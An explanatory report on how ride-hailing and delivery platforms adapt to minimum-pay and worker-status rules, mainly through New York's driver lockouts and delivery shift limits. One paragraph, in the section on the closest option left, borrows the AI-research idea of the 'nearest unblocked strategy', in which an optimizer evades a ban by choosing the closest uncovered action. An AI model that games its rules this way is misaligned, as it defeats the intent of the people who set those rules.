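# How labor platforms change their apps and algorithms in response to pay and worker-status rules

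## What the rules regulate and what platforms can still change

Labor platforms are companies that match customers with workers through an app and use software to set the terms of each job. Uber and Lyft sell rides this way, DoorDash, Deliveroo and Glovo deliver meals, and other companies offer cleaning, care work and translation. The World Bank estimates that 435 million people worldwide earn income through such platforms, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The usual figure for the European Union is about 43 million, which Simet and Bacciarelli also give in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026).

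Some cities, states and countries now regulate what platforms pay workers or which workers they must treat as employees. Platforms often respond by changing something the rule does not cover. They may limit who can log in, move the screen that asks customers for a tip, raise the fees on an order, or have another company sign the workers' contracts.

### Pay by the job

When a customer orders a meal, the platform's software picks a courier and sends an offer to the courier's phone, which the courier can accept or decline. The software also calculates the pay for each job, and the courier has no one to bargain with over it. The same software tracks the delivery, records ratings and cancellations, and can shut down an account. This is commonly called algorithmic management, which The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* describes as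 software that helps assign work or make decisions about workers.

Many platforms exercise this control and still treat their workers as self-employed. Worker status is whether the law treats someone as an employee, self-employed or something in between. It matters because minimum wage laws generally cover only employees. In the United States, employees may be entitled to a minimum wage and overtime pay under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal wage law, but independent contractors are not, according to National Law Review's *DOL Issues Final Rule Adopting ‘Two Core Factors’ Approach to Independent Contractor*. A self-employed courier who waits 40 minutes for an order therefore has no claim to wages for that time.

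Couriers also buy their own bicycles, batteries and phone plans. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which sets minimum pay for the city's delivery workers, puts these costs at $2.26 per hour of work on an electric bicycle in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The notice is one of the most detailed public accounts of how that pay is calculated.

### Waiting time

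If a platform pays 10 dollars for each half-hour job, a courier who gets two jobs in an hour earns 20 dollars, and one who gets a single job earns 10. The pay per job is the same, so the whole difference comes from the half hour the second courier spent waiting.

Regulators therefore split a worker's logged-in time in two. Trip time is the time a worker spends on an accepted job; DCWP counts it from the moment the worker accepts an offer until the worker completes or cancels the trip, and other rules set the start and end differently. On-call time is time in which the worker is logged in and available but has no job. The utilization rate is the share of logged-in time that goes to jobs:

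utilization rate = trip time ÷ (trip time + on-call time)

Hourly earnings then follow from a single multiplication:

earnings per logged-in hour = pay per hour of trip time × utilization rate

Both couriers in the example earn 20 dollars per hour of trip time. The first has a utilization rate of 100 percent and the second 50 percent.

In practice, couriers spend much of their time waiting. DCWP calculated from records it subpoenaed from the delivery companies that New York workers spent 24 of every 60 logged-in minutes on call, a utilization rate of 60 percent. Human Rights Watch (2026), in *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections*, gives a similar range from its research in the United States and a dozen other countries, where workers described waiting without pay for 30 to 50 percent of their hours. The two sources roughly agree, though company records are firmer evidence than workers' recollections.

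The utilization rate can also change substantially while the price of a job stays the same. In New York, the combined utilization rate of Uber Eats, Grubhub and DoorDash fell from 68 percent in the first quarter of 2021 to 52 percent in the second quarter of 2022. At a constant $30 per hour of trip time, a drop of that size would cut a courier's overall hourly pay from $20.40 to $15.60.

Platforms have considerable influence over the utilization rate because they decide how many workers may log in for a given volume of orders. Having many idle couriers speeds up deliveries, and a platform that pays only by the job pays almost nothing for their waiting time. Relay, a New York courier company, paid its workers for on-call time before the city required it, and DCWP reports that Relay had a high utilization rate. One company is weak evidence, but a high rate is consistent with the incentive to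 reduce idle time when a platform pays for it.

Companies and regulators disagree about whether all on-call time is work. Uber Eats, Grubhub and DoorDash argued to DCWP that it should exclude the time before an offer that the worker declines or lets expire, and the time between a last delivery and logging off. By that definition, utilization was about 87 percent. The companies have a point, since a courier can stay logged in for an hour and decline every offer. DCWP answered that considering offers is part of the job when pay is so uncertain, and it followed the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC), which sets drivers' minimum pay and counts all on-call time. The definition made a large difference to the minimum rate. With a target of $19.96 for every logged-in hour, a utilization rate of 60 percent yields a minimum of about $33 per hour of trip time, while the companies' 87 percent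 would have yielded about $23.

A courier can wait for orders from one company while carrying an order for another. Workers in New York spent 17.7 percent of their time logged into more than one app in late 2021, and DCWP lowered its minimum rate so that two companies would not both pay for the same minutes.

### Pay rules and status rules

A pay rule, such as New York City's for delivery workers, sets minimum pay without changing worker status. Seyfarth's *New York City Enacts Various Laws Regulating App-Based Delivery Platforms* (2026) describes two options for platforms at the rates in force that January. A platform could pay its workers as a group at least $21.44 for each hour they spent logged in, with the same minimum for each worker's own trip time. Or it could pay each worker $35.73 per hour of trip time and nothing for waiting. The second rate is the first divided by 0.6, so a platform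 with average utilization (workers on trips for 60% of their logged-in time) would spend the same either way. The city has since raised the $21.44 rate to $22.13, according to its *Notice of Rights for NYC Restaurant Delivery Workers*.

A status rule governs whether a worker is classified as an employee. If the worker is an employee, the minimum wage applies, along with whatever sick pay, insurance and protection against dismissal the country gives employees. The largest current example is the European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which contains a presumption of employment. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that once the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, the worker counts as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. What happens in practice counts for more than what the contract calls the relationship. Member states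 had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so on time, according to an EUobserver count cited in 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026).

The United States has no such federal presumption. On 19 November 2026, the U.S. Department of Labor announced a new test of worker status, effective 22 January 2027. It is the department's third version since 2021. Investigators are to give most weight to how much control the company has over the work and whether workers can raise their profit through their own initiative or investment. States and cities may keep their own stricter tests.

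Under a test of this sort, the app's design is evidence of a worker's status. Crowell & Moring's *Back To Basics* (2026) summarizes the department's example of a food delivery platform. The control factor favors employment if the platform hides expected delivery times, order sizes and guaranteed pay, and penalizes workers who decline orders. It favors self-employment if the platform shows the pay in advance and lets workers choose their hours, refuse orders without penalty and work for competitors. A company can therefore improve its legal position much more by changing a screen and dropping a penalty than by rewriting the contract, because the American test, like the European directive, gives more weight to actual practice than to wording. Such a redesign can also benefit workers if they can really refuse a bad job, though an outsider may find it hard to tell how free they are to do so.

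Pay rules and employee status can bring workers similar amounts before expenses. DCWP projected that its pay rule would give workers $23.56 an hour by 2025, before inflation adjustments, compared with $23.21 in wages and benefits if the platforms employed them. But self-employed workers pay their own expenses, which would leave them $20.74 under the pay rule. Some laws combine the two approaches. The treaty on platform work that the International Labour Organization, the United Nations' labor agency, adopted in June 2026 requires at least the minimum wage for workers in an employment relationship. It only encourages adequate pay for the rest and, as Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work* notes, contains no presumption of employment.

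### The levers that remain

A lever here means anything a platform can change by its own decision. Under a pay rule, a platform usually keeps these:

- Access to the app: it can refuse to let approved workers log in, as Uber and Lyft did to drivers in New York.
- Job offers: it can send more of the work to fewer people, so that they wait less.
- Pay above the floor: it can cut bonuses and better-paid jobs back toward the minimum.
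- Interface: it can make tipping harder or later for the customer.
- Customer fees: it can add a charge to each order.
- Presence in the market: it can leave the city, or threaten to.

Under a status rule the list is somewhat different:

- Control through the app: it can loosen the features that make workers look like employees.
- Contract form: it can add a substitution clause, a term that lets a worker send someone else to do the job.
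- Choice of employer: it can use a fleet intermediary, a separate company that engages the workers and supplies their labor.
- Access to work: it can hire fewer people and put them on fixed shifts.
- Customer fees: it can pass on the cost of wages and social insurance.
- Presence in the market: it can leave the country, or threaten to.

Not all companies can make the same changes. Relay told DCWP that it had no app for customers and so could not pass higher costs on to them, and that restaurants would have to absorb the costs or charge for delivery themselves.

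A platform can reduce what it owes under an hourly pay rule by limiting how many couriers log in. If 100 couriers log in for an hour and spend a combined 60 hours on trips, a rule that requires $20 for every logged-in hour costs the platform $2,000. If the platform admits only 75 couriers and they make the same deliveries, the cost falls to $1,500 and utilization rises from 60 to 80 percent. Each courier who is logged in still receives the full $20. The other 25 earn nothing, and any time they spend waiting for a place doesn't count as on-call time because they are not logged in.

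### The closest option left

The cases from New York, California, Europe, Seattle and Minneapolis bear on whether a profit-maximizing company will respond to a rule by choosing the permitted action closest to the forbidden one. It won't necessarily do so, because the most profitable permitted action might be very different, such as leaving a city, or it might be to raise prices and do what the legislature hoped for. Still, there is reason to expect close substitutes, because whatever made the forbidden action profitable is likely to make similar actions profitable too. For example, locking workers out of the app spares the platform the cost of idle workers, just as leaving their waiting time unpaid does.

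AI researchers call the option in question the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the option closest to a forbidden one that still serves the same goal and that the ban does not cover. According to Arbital's online reference entry *Nearest unblocked strategy*, it should be expected when someone chooses actions for their results and has so many possible actions that no rule-writer can be sure of having listed all the relevant ones. In tic-tac-toe, one can forbid the center square and check every other square for a substitute, but there is no such complete list of options in a delivery market. The entry also claims that businesses that keep to the letter of the law very often end up just outside a new prohibition, but it gives no cases. There is no agreed measure of closeness, so in each case one has to ask how little the company changed and whether the same people bore the same cost.

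The answer also depends on distinguishing adaptations from violations. An adaptation is a change that a platform makes to a lever in response to a rule, and it is lawful unless a regulator or court has found otherwise. A violation is a breach that a regulator or court has found, or an alleged breach that a company has settled, though a settlement is weaker evidence than a finding. Limits on logging in were an adaptation that New York had openly permitted. DCWP wrote in 2023 that delivery apps "may choose to self-impose restrictions on platform access if they wish." Paying a courier less than the minimum would be a violation, and the courier could file a complaint and might recover the money. Enforcement deals with violations, but an adaptation stays lawful until a patch, meaning a later rule, forbids it. Only adaptations are direct evidence on the question about the closest option, because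 a company that simply underpays has not looked for a way around the rule. An adaptation can still be relabeled a violation years later, if a court decides that what the company called self-employment was employment all along.

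## New York's driver pay formula and the lockouts at Uber and Lyft

New York City has set minimum pay for Uber and Lyft drivers since February 2019. The TLC, the city's taxi regulator, adjusts the per-trip minimum for the time drivers spend without a passenger, so the companies should have to pay more per trip when drivers wait a lot. In 2024 both companies reduced the waiting time in the official figures by locking drivers out of their apps.

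The rule grew out of a 2018 study that the TLC commissioned from the economists James Parrott and Michael Reich. They found that drivers' median hourly earnings had fallen from $25.78 to $22.90 in 13 months, and that 85 percent of drivers earned less than the equivalent of a $15 minimum wage. The city council passed Local Law 150 that August, requiring the TLC to set a minimum payment per trip. The TLC adopted its formula in December, and Lyft sued without success.

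### The formula

The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2023) explains where the numbers came from. A per-mile rate, originally $0.631, covers the car, fuel, maintenance and insurance. A per-minute rate provides the driver's take-home pay. For that, the TLC started from $17.22 an hour, made up of the $15 minimum wage, 90 cents for paid time off and $1.32 for the payroll tax that an employer would otherwise pay. Dividing by 60 gives $0.287 a minute. The formula then divides both parts by the utilization rate:

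minimum pay = (per-mile rate × miles ÷ utilization rate) + (per-minute rate × minutes ÷ utilization rate)

The TLC's sample trip is 7.5 miles and takes 30 minutes. At the 2019 rates, the distance is worth $4.73 and the time $8.61, for a total of $13.34. Dividing that total by the 58 percent utilization rate that the TLC chose raises the minimum pay to $23.00.

For drivers, only time with a passenger in the car counts as trip time, so driving to a pickup lowers the utilization rate. At 58 percent, a driver has a passenger for about 35 minutes of each logged-in hour. Dividing by the utilization rate raises the pay for those minutes enough to cover the whole hour, which brings the driver back to $17.22.

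This works only if the utilization rate in the formula is close to the real one. If drivers had passengers for 50 percent of their time while the formula still used 58, their take-home pay would fall to $14.84 an hour. The TLC therefore needed to update the utilization rate from time to time, and each update would change what the companies owed. *Proposed Rules* (2023), the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's slides for a March 2023 hearing, gives the minimum for the sample trip at that year's higher pay rates: $31.05 at 50 percent utilization, $28.75 at 54 percent and $26.76 at 58 percent.

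### Why locking drivers out saves money

Parrott and Reich expected the companies to raise utilization by admitting fewer new drivers, lining up the next ride before the current one ended and promoting shared rides. But shared rides fell by about 95 percent after the rule took effect, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025).

In March 2023 the TLC adopted a rule for updating the utilization rate. Each January it would calculate the industry's rate for the previous calendar year. If the result was at least 53 percent, the formula would keep using 58 percent. If it was lower, the formula would switch to the actual rate in March and use it for a year.

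This meant that the minimum jumped if utilization fell below 53 percent. Suppose drivers log 1,000 hours in a year and have passengers for 520 of them, which is 52 percent utilization. The minimum for the sample trip then rises from $26.76 to about $29.86 the next year, before inflation. If the companies instead lock drivers out for 19 of the idle hours and provide the same rides, utilization reaches 53 percent and the minimum stays at $26.76. The companies avoid an 11.5 percent increase in the minimum by cutting logged-in time by less than 2 percent.

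Lockouts saved Uber and Lyft money a year later, because the TLC would use one year's records to set the next year's minimum pay. Both companies pay by the trip, so an extra idle driver costs them nothing that day, whereas an idle courier costs money on an app that pays for every logged-in hour.

The industry was also very close to the step. By the TLC's account, utilization was 53.3 percent from May 2023 through April 2024, the last twelve months before the lockouts. That period spans two calendar years, so it isn't the figure the TLC would have tested, but it shows how little room the companies had.

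Because the rate covered the whole industry, one company's idle drivers could raise the other's costs. If Uber accounts for three of every four logged-in hours and has a utilization rate of 55 percent, while Lyft's is 46 percent, the industry average is 52.75 percent. Uber would pass the test on its own but would have to raise its minimum pay by about 10 percent along with Lyft. An Uber spokesperson complained in 2024 that the rule "bizarrely holds Uber responsible for Lyft's failures," according to a Bloomberg story that the Press Herald carried. TLC data did show that Uber's drivers were busier that year. Lyft replied that the formula favored Uber, because Uber's busier drivers pulled the calculated minimum down. That complaint is hard to follow, since a lower minimum also reduces Lyft's costs.

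An industry average can also spread lockouts from one company to the other. A driver whom Uber locks out may wait on Lyft's app instead, which leaves the industry average unchanged and makes Lyft's own figures worse. The TLC later called this a "race to the bottom" in which the second company locks out drivers to avoid a surplus.

### From the first limits to the summer of 2024

The companies first restricted drivers' access to their apps in 2019, within months of the pay rule. The TLC had originally planned to replace the shared 58 percent utilization rate with a separate rate for each company after a year, so each had a reason to raise its own quickly. Bloomberg describes a "lockout war" that lasted until the pandemic began in spring 2020. The TLC then suspended its calculations because ridership had collapsed, and 58 percent stayed in the formula.

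Everyone involved knew about lockouts by the time the TLC returned to the subject. The commission dropped the idea of company-specific utilization rates and proposed an industry-wide floor of 56 percent. Drivers and companies both asked it to reduce the incentive for lockouts, and it lowered the floor to 53 percent. The concession came at drivers' expense, because if actual utilization were 53 percent while the pay formula used 58 percent, their take-home pay per logged-in hour would be almost 9 percent below the TLC's target.

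Uber stopped signing up new drivers in April 2023, "largely due to" the pay rule, according to a statement on its website that Bloomberg quoted. In May 2024 it began locking out existing drivers. The lockouts were unpredictable and sometimes lasted more than an hour. On June 14 Lyft told its drivers by email that it would soon have to do the same, and it then began its own lockouts.

Mayor Eric Adams announced an agreement with the companies on July 31. According to Documented's *Uber Still Locks Drivers Out Of The App Despite NYC Deal* (2024), Uber would phase out lockouts by Labor Day, Lyft would keep them to a minimum, and both would stop taking on new drivers. In return, the city held off on further regulation. The Independent Drivers Guild, which represents drivers, welcomed the deal, while the rival New York Taxi Workers Alliance called it a corporate giveaway.

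Drivers told Documented that lockouts continued as the deadline passed. In a Guild survey, 98 percent of drivers reported lockouts in August, according to BK Reader's *Data Shows Uber Lockouts Make Major Impact on City’s Rideshare Drivers*. Drivers with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, so the percentage may be too high, but lockouts had clearly continued. Uber ended its lockouts in September. News 12 New York (2024) reported that Lyft's were still going on in mid-October. They ended later.

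### Bloomberg's investigation

After the companies called lockouts rare, Bloomberg set out to document them. Only the company and the driver know when a lockout happens, so the reporters collected screenshots from drivers. Leon Yin, who worked on the project, describes the method in *Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies’ Labor Lockouts*, an article for the Global Investigative Journalism Network. Drivers sent their screenshots to an automated WhatsApp account and answered a few questions by pressing buttons. The reporters checked the company and time on each image and discarded those they could not confirm. Over three weeks from mid-August 2024, nearly 900 drivers, about 1 percent of those registered in the city, sent more than 7,300 screenshots. The reporters also gathered details from 119 conversations with drivers.

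Lockouts occurred at almost every hour of every day. Uber locked out 81 drivers a total of 109 times during periods when it had guaranteed them access. The reporters also recorded prices at 83 fixed addresses every ten minutes and found more than 430 lockouts near an area with surge pricing, where Uber or Lyft charges more because riders outnumber available drivers. In nearly half of these cases, the surge price rose after the lockout.

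Those findings are hard to reconcile with Uber's explanation that it locked drivers out when demand fell too far below supply. They don't disprove it, because a driver near a surge area may still be in a quiet one, and prices can rise after a lockout for other reasons. Drivers chose whether to take part, so the screenshots show when lockouts occurred but not what share of drivers or working hours they affected. Collection also began two weeks after the mayor's agreement, when Uber was supposed to be phasing out lockouts, so the screenshots may be a poor guide to how frequent lockouts had been in June.

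Bloomberg's evidence on income comes mainly from individual drivers. Nikoloz Tsulukidze said that he used to make $300 to $350 in ten hours but now "barely made $170," and that Uber shut him out four or five times a day. Another full-time driver reported a similar drop, and some told Bloomberg they had lost up to half their income. Amadou Diallo, quoted in West Hawaii Today (2024) that December, had gone from as much as $350 on a weekend day to less than $200, before expenses. These losses may be larger than is typical, because people who speak to reporters about lost income have often lost more than most.

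Bloomberg also ran six months of trip records through the pay formula under different assumptions. It estimated that each company had withheld millions of dollars by raising measured utilization. This loss is separate from the hours drivers spend locked out, because higher measured utilization lowers the minimum pay for every driver in the city, including those who were never locked out.

Advocates gave much higher figures. The Taxi Workers Alliance put the loss at $5,000 to $8,000 per driver a year, according to the Brooklyn Eagle (2024). For the city's roughly 81,000 app-based drivers, that would come to about $400 million to $650 million a year. City Comptroller Brad Lander, the city's chief financial officer, said that lockouts could cost drivers more than $1 billion a year, but his press release, *Comptroller Lander & Taxi Workers Alliance Demand an End* (New York City Comptroller, 2024),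 doesn't show how he reached the number. Income records for all drivers would be better evidence, and Lander had asked the TLC for those from June, July and August in his *Letter to Taxi and Limousine Commission on Utilization Rates* (New York City Comptroller, 2024).

### Manipulation or an expected response

Lander, who had sponsored the 2018 law as a council member, accused the companies of manipulating how many drivers appeared to be waiting. A lawyer for the Taxi Workers Alliance said the companies had "corrupted the dataset" and compared a lockout to a boss punching out an employee's time card while the employee is still at work. The Alliance petitioned the TLC to throw out the data from the lockout period, because closing the loophole only for the future would still leave drivers with a minimum pay rate that the lockouts had held down.

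Both companies acknowledged the lockouts, and neither claimed they were good for drivers. Uber told Bloomberg that they were "horrible" but that the rule forced it either to restrict access when demand was low or to remove drivers from the app altogether. Lyft said it used lockouts nowhere else.

Uber made its fullest argument in a February 2025 comment included in the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Proposed Rules* (2025). It rejected the word "manipulation" and argued that the TLC had expected access limits all along. According to Uber, TLC staff said in October 2022 that platforms would probably restrict access to stay above the floor, and Parrott and Reich had alluded to such restrictions in 2018. Uber also quoted the two economists' view that higher utilization benefits drivers because they can fit more rides into each hour.

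Uber is right that the TLC foresaw lockouts. In its March 2023 notice, the commission gave them as the reason for lowering the floor, and in its slides that month it called them the companies' choice. The 2018 study gives Uber less support. The passage that the TLC quotes from the pages Uber cites is about "limiting the entry of new drivers," and turning away an applicant does much less harm than shutting out a driver who has already bought or rented a car and started a shift. The point about fitting in more rides is also true only of logged-in hours. Drivers told Bloomberg that they spent hours refreshing the app and driving around the city trying to get back online, unpaid time that the utilization figures leave out.

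The two sides also disagree about hiring. The TLC says the companies kept adding drivers for years and then locked people out to deal with the surplus. Uber told the commission that it had kept a waiting list since January 2024 and strictly limited new drivers. But the mayor's July agreement included a hiring pause, which he would have had little reason to include if both companies had already stopped hiring.

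City officials called the lockouts a loophole, in effect conceding that the pay rule allowed them. The companies had adapted to the rule by replacing the unpaid waiting it was meant to end with something very similar, except that they no longer had to report the time as waiting.

Drivers also alleged collusion, and in January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Uber and Lyft had coordinated to limit pay. The lockouts at both companies are weak evidence of an agreement, because the formula gave each company a reason to lock out drivers on its own.

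### The 2025 rule

In November 2024 Uber petitioned the TLC for a change that would have cut driver pay by 6 percent, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Proposes 6% Pay Cut for NYC Drivers*. The TLC instead proposed raising driver pay that winter, adopted a revised version of its proposal in June 2025 and put it into effect on August 1.

The new minimum for the sample trip was $29.07, about 5 percent more than in 2024. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2025) had proposed $29.38, but Uber and Lyft objected that the commission treated financed cars as almost worthless once drivers had paid them off. The commission accepted that older cars keep some resale value and lowered the per-mile rate from the proposed $0.879 to $0.850.

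It also introduced separate utilization rates for time and distance. The per-minute part of the formula now uses 53.3 percent, the share of time that drivers spend with a passenger. The per-mile part uses 68.5 percent, the share of miles that they drive with a passenger. The mileage rate is higher because drivers who park between trips add time without a passenger but no miles. This higher rate lowers the companies' costs. With 53.3 percent in both parts, the sample trip would have cost them about $31.70.

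Both rates come from the twelve months before the lockouts, so the data that the Taxi Workers Alliance called corrupted did not affect them. Uber objected that the TLC had picked the period afterward, without telling the companies that it would count. More importantly, the TLC ended the automatic yearly update. It will publish utilization figures but change the rates in the formula only through a new rulemaking, with public comment. A company that raises its measured utilization by locking out drivers therefore no longer automatically gets a lower minimum the next March. Uber complained that this lets the TLC revise the rate whenever it likes, without a stated standard. The complaint has some merit, but the same discretion allows the TLC to disregard figures that lockouts have distorted.

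The rule also regulates lockouts directly:

- A company must give a driver 72 hours' notice before it restricts the driver's access on a given day.
- Once a driver has logged in to take trips, the company must keep the app open to that driver for at least 16 hours. The period starts again after eight consecutive hours offline.
- A company may still cut off a driver without notice for missing license credentials, for breaking TLC rules, including the limits on driving hours, or for breaking its own rules, including those against misconduct and excessive refusal or cancellation of trips.
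- Each failure to give notice or access carries a $500 fine.

The TLC chose 16 hours because many drivers work the morning rush, take a long break and return for the evening. Uber warned that drivers could stay logged in without intending to work, which would lower utilization and lead to another pay increase. The exception for excessive refusals gives Uber some protection, at least against drivers it offers trips to. Uber also pointed out that demand might surge after it had already told drivers to stay home that day.

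A company can still legally lock a driver out for a whole day if it gives three days' notice. The TLC told the companies that its notice requirements "do not mandate platform access." A scheduled lockout is the closest option left to the mid-shift lockout that the rule forbids, but it harms drivers less because they can plan to work for the other company or take the day off. Lockouts are also less useful to companies now that minimum pay no longer follows utilization automatically. Companies must report when and why they made a driver unavailable, with "supply management" as one of the reasons, so the TLC can see when they use scheduled lockouts.

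### Since August 2025

The pay formula is still in force. Its minimum per-mile and per-minute rates rose by 3.36 percent on March 1, 2026, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Industry Notice #26-03* (2026). The increase brings the driver's minimum pay for the sample trip to about $30.

The dispute has since moved to permanent removal from the app, which Uber had named in 2024 as the alternative to lockouts. Local Law 52 of 2026 generally bars large ride-hailing companies from removing a driver without just cause or a "bona fide economic reason." Uber and Lyft both sued in June, arguing that the law would force them to keep unsafe drivers, including some accused of sexual misconduct (CTV News). In July, a federal judge blocked enforcement against the two companies, finding them likely to show that the law substantially impairs their contracts with drivers (Mealey's, *Judge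 Grants Injunction To Uber, Lyft*, 2026). The city asked a federal appeals court to lift the injunction (Atkins, *NYC Asks 2nd Circ. To Greenlight Uber, Lyft Deactivation Law*, September 15, 2026), and a group of unions and workers' advocates joined it in asking the court to let the law take effect (Smith, *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*, September 25, 2026).

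## New York's delivery pay rule and the limits on logging in

A rule from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has set a minimum pay rate for delivery workers since December 2023. For Uber and Lyft drivers, the Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) used a yearly, industry-wide average of utilization, but a delivery company measures its own utilization every week, and idle workers can cost it money that same week. Delivery companies therefore have a more direct reason to limit who can log in, and the restaurant apps have done so mainly through scheduled shifts.

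The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) adopted the rule in June 2023, and the companies sued. State judges delayed enforcement against Uber Eats, DoorDash and Grubhub until December 2023 and against Relay until July 2025, according to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption* for its latest amendments. The rule also covers Fantuan and HungryPanda, two smaller restaurant apps, and since January 2026 the grocery apps Instacart and Shipt.

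### Two ways to pay

DCWP lets companies comply through either a standard method or an alternative method. Under the standard method, a company owes its workers as a group the current minimum of $22.13 for every logged-in hour, but it owes each worker individually only for trip time. The company decides how to divide the pay for waiting time, so a courier may get nothing for an afternoon of waiting if the company pays its workforce enough overall. Workers and elected officials asked DCWP to guarantee each person pay for their own on-call hours, but it preferred to let companies decide how to divide that pay.

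Under the alternative method, companies must now pay at least $36.88 per hour of trip time ($22.13 divided by 0.6) but need not pay for waiting time. A company may use this method only in weeks when its utilization rate is at least 53 percent, apart from two exempt weeks a year. To set that threshold, DCWP used company records to calculate the standard deviation of weekly utilization at each of the three large apps, then subtracted the median, 7 percentage points, from the 60 percent average.

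DCWP illustrates both methods with a company whose 5,000 workers spend 55,000 hours on trips and 45,000 on call in one week. At the current rate, the company would owe $2,213,000 under the standard method and about $2,029,000 under the alternative. The alternative is cheaper because the company's utilization rate is 55 percent, below the 60 percent used to calculate the alternative's higher hourly rate. A courier with 30 hours of trip time would be guaranteed $1,106.50 under the alternative method. Under the standard method, the courier would be guaranteed only $663.90, and the company would decide how much of the on-call pay to add.

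The comparison reverses when workers are busier. This is what an hour of trip time costs a company at different utilization rates:

| Utilization rate | Standard method | Alternative method |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $44.26 | Exempt weeks only |
| 53% | $41.75 | $36.88 |
| 60% | $36.88 | $36.88 |
| 70% | $31.61 | $36.88 |
| 80% | $27.66 | $36.88 |

A company on the standard method saves $22.13 for every idle hour it eliminates. On the alternative method, it saves nothing by reducing idle time as long as utilization stays above 53 percent. It saves by shortening trips, which DCWP expected companies to do by bundling orders, sending couriers closer to the time the food is ready, and listing nearby restaurants first. But if utilization falls just below 53 percent, the company has to use the standard method and its costs rise by about 13 percent. The TLC's old formula also had a threshold where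 costs jumped, but under this rule a week below the threshold affects only that week's pay.

### From open log-ins to scheduled shifts

DCWP's first proposal, in 2022, contained only the standard method. The apps and some workers warned that companies would respond by restricting log-ins and making it harder to turn down offers. DCWP then added the alternative method, adapted from a proposal by Uber Eats, DoorDash and Grubhub, so that the companies could keep letting couriers wait for offers. DCWP predicted that all three would use it and would allow about 40 minutes of waiting for every 60 minutes of trips.

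Uber Eats and DoorDash had already discussed access limits when they objected to having to switch methods if utilization fell below 53 percent. Both suggested that the rule instead make a company stop admitting new workers until the rate recovered. DCWP saw no need to require this, since companies could restrict access on their own.

In the third quarter of 2023, the last before enforcement, utilization across the industry was about 44 percent, based on hours the companies reported. With trip time unchanged, the companies would have needed to cut on-call time by 31 percent to reach 53 percent. DCWP gave them until April 1, 2024, to reach that rate and let them use the alternative method at any utilization rate until then.

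That month, Khafagy (2024) reported in *City Data Shows Success of NY Minimum Wage for App Workers* that the apps had mostly chosen the alternative method, which then required $29.93 per hour of trip time. They had also begun requiring workers to book shifts in advance in order to log in. By his figures, utilization had risen to about 54 percent, barely above the new floor. That floor probably explains why companies would want to reduce waiting time even though they owed nothing for it.

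DCWP later wrote that the restaurant apps had adapted mainly by letting workers choose among scheduled shifts and limiting unscheduled access. It described the apps as a group and did not say which company restricted log-ins first or how strict each one was.

By the second quarter of 2025, utilization had reached about 80 percent, far above what the alternative method required, probably because most companies had switched to the standard method of paying for all logged-in time. They were paying about $26 per hour of trip time, and the alternative method required $35.73, so companies still using it would have been underpaying on an enormous scale. The alternative method gave companies no incentive to push utilization above 60 percent, as DCWP had correctly reasoned, but they could choose a method each week, and the standard method became cheaper once they had cut most of the waiting.

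The 80 percent figure comes from the companies' own reports. DoorDash has since settled a dispute over unpaid on-call time, so the true rate may have been lower.

Access limits may also have saved the companies a smaller amount that DCWP did not intend. When it set the minimum, DCWP deducted $3.60 an hour because workers often waited on two apps at once. Workers now wait much less, so their waiting time on different apps probably overlaps less, and the deduction may now be too large. DCWP acknowledged in 2023 that this could happen, but the current minimum is still the 2023 rate adjusted for inflation, with the deduction built in.

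The grocery apps Instacart and Shipt told DCWP in 2025 that they would limit on-call time if they had to pay for it. Shipt said it might offer trips with less notice and restrict which areas workers could take orders from. By then the city was treating restrictions on access as an ordinary part of compliance. DCWP gave both companies until July 1, 2026, to start paying for on-call time, partly so that they could change their platforms to "limit excessive on-call time."

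### Workers' reports and the city's data

Kevin Zhou, a delivery worker, said in Khafagy's 2024 article that the constant threat of lockouts made it hard to support his family. He belonged to Justice for App Workers, a coalition that supported minimum pay but wanted the city to also protect workers from lockouts. A spokesperson for the coalition said that people who depended on the apps to survive could not log in.

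DCWP's data seemed to contradict them. About 106,000 people worked for the apps each week, and customers placed about 2.6 million orders, the same as before enforcement began. Khafagy concluded that mass lockouts were not occurring.

Both accounts could be true. A weekly headcount includes everyone who logged in at least once, so a courier who got in on Monday and was shut out for the rest of the week still counts. Hours are a better measure of access, and time spent waiting had already fallen by 23 percent. The headcount later fell too, from about 107,000 in the third quarter of 2023 to 74,000 in the second quarter of 2025. Most of the decline was among people who logged in during a week but took no trips, whose number fell from about 31,000 before the rule to 2,400 afterward.

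DCWP considers this a good result. Time on trips increased, so in its view workers lost only unpaid time. That is true of the workforce as a whole, but it doesn't show what happened to individual workers. Someone who disappeared from the figures may have found other work, moved to a different app or tried every day to book a shift.

The city cannot distinguish these cases from its records. DCWP originally wanted companies to record every time a worker connected to an app. After Uber Eats, Grubhub and DoorDash objected to parts of the reporting rules, DCWP exempted connections that involved no trip time or on-call time. Companies therefore need not record a courier who opens the app, finds no shift available and closes it. DCWP's pay rule has no equivalent of the TLC's reporting requirement for lockouts or its 16 hours of guaranteed access.

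### Disputes over which hours count

A company that limits log-ins saves money but has fewer workers waiting for orders. It could save the same money and keep those workers available by leaving some of their on-call time out of the pay calculation. Under the standard method, leaving out 1,000 on-call hours lowers the calculated pay by $22,130. Unlike limiting log-ins, this approach depends on how the company reads the rule, and a wrong reading is a violation.

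In 2023, the large app companies failed to exclude the time workers spend waiting before an offer they decline. The grocery companies later contested other parts of DCWP's definitions.

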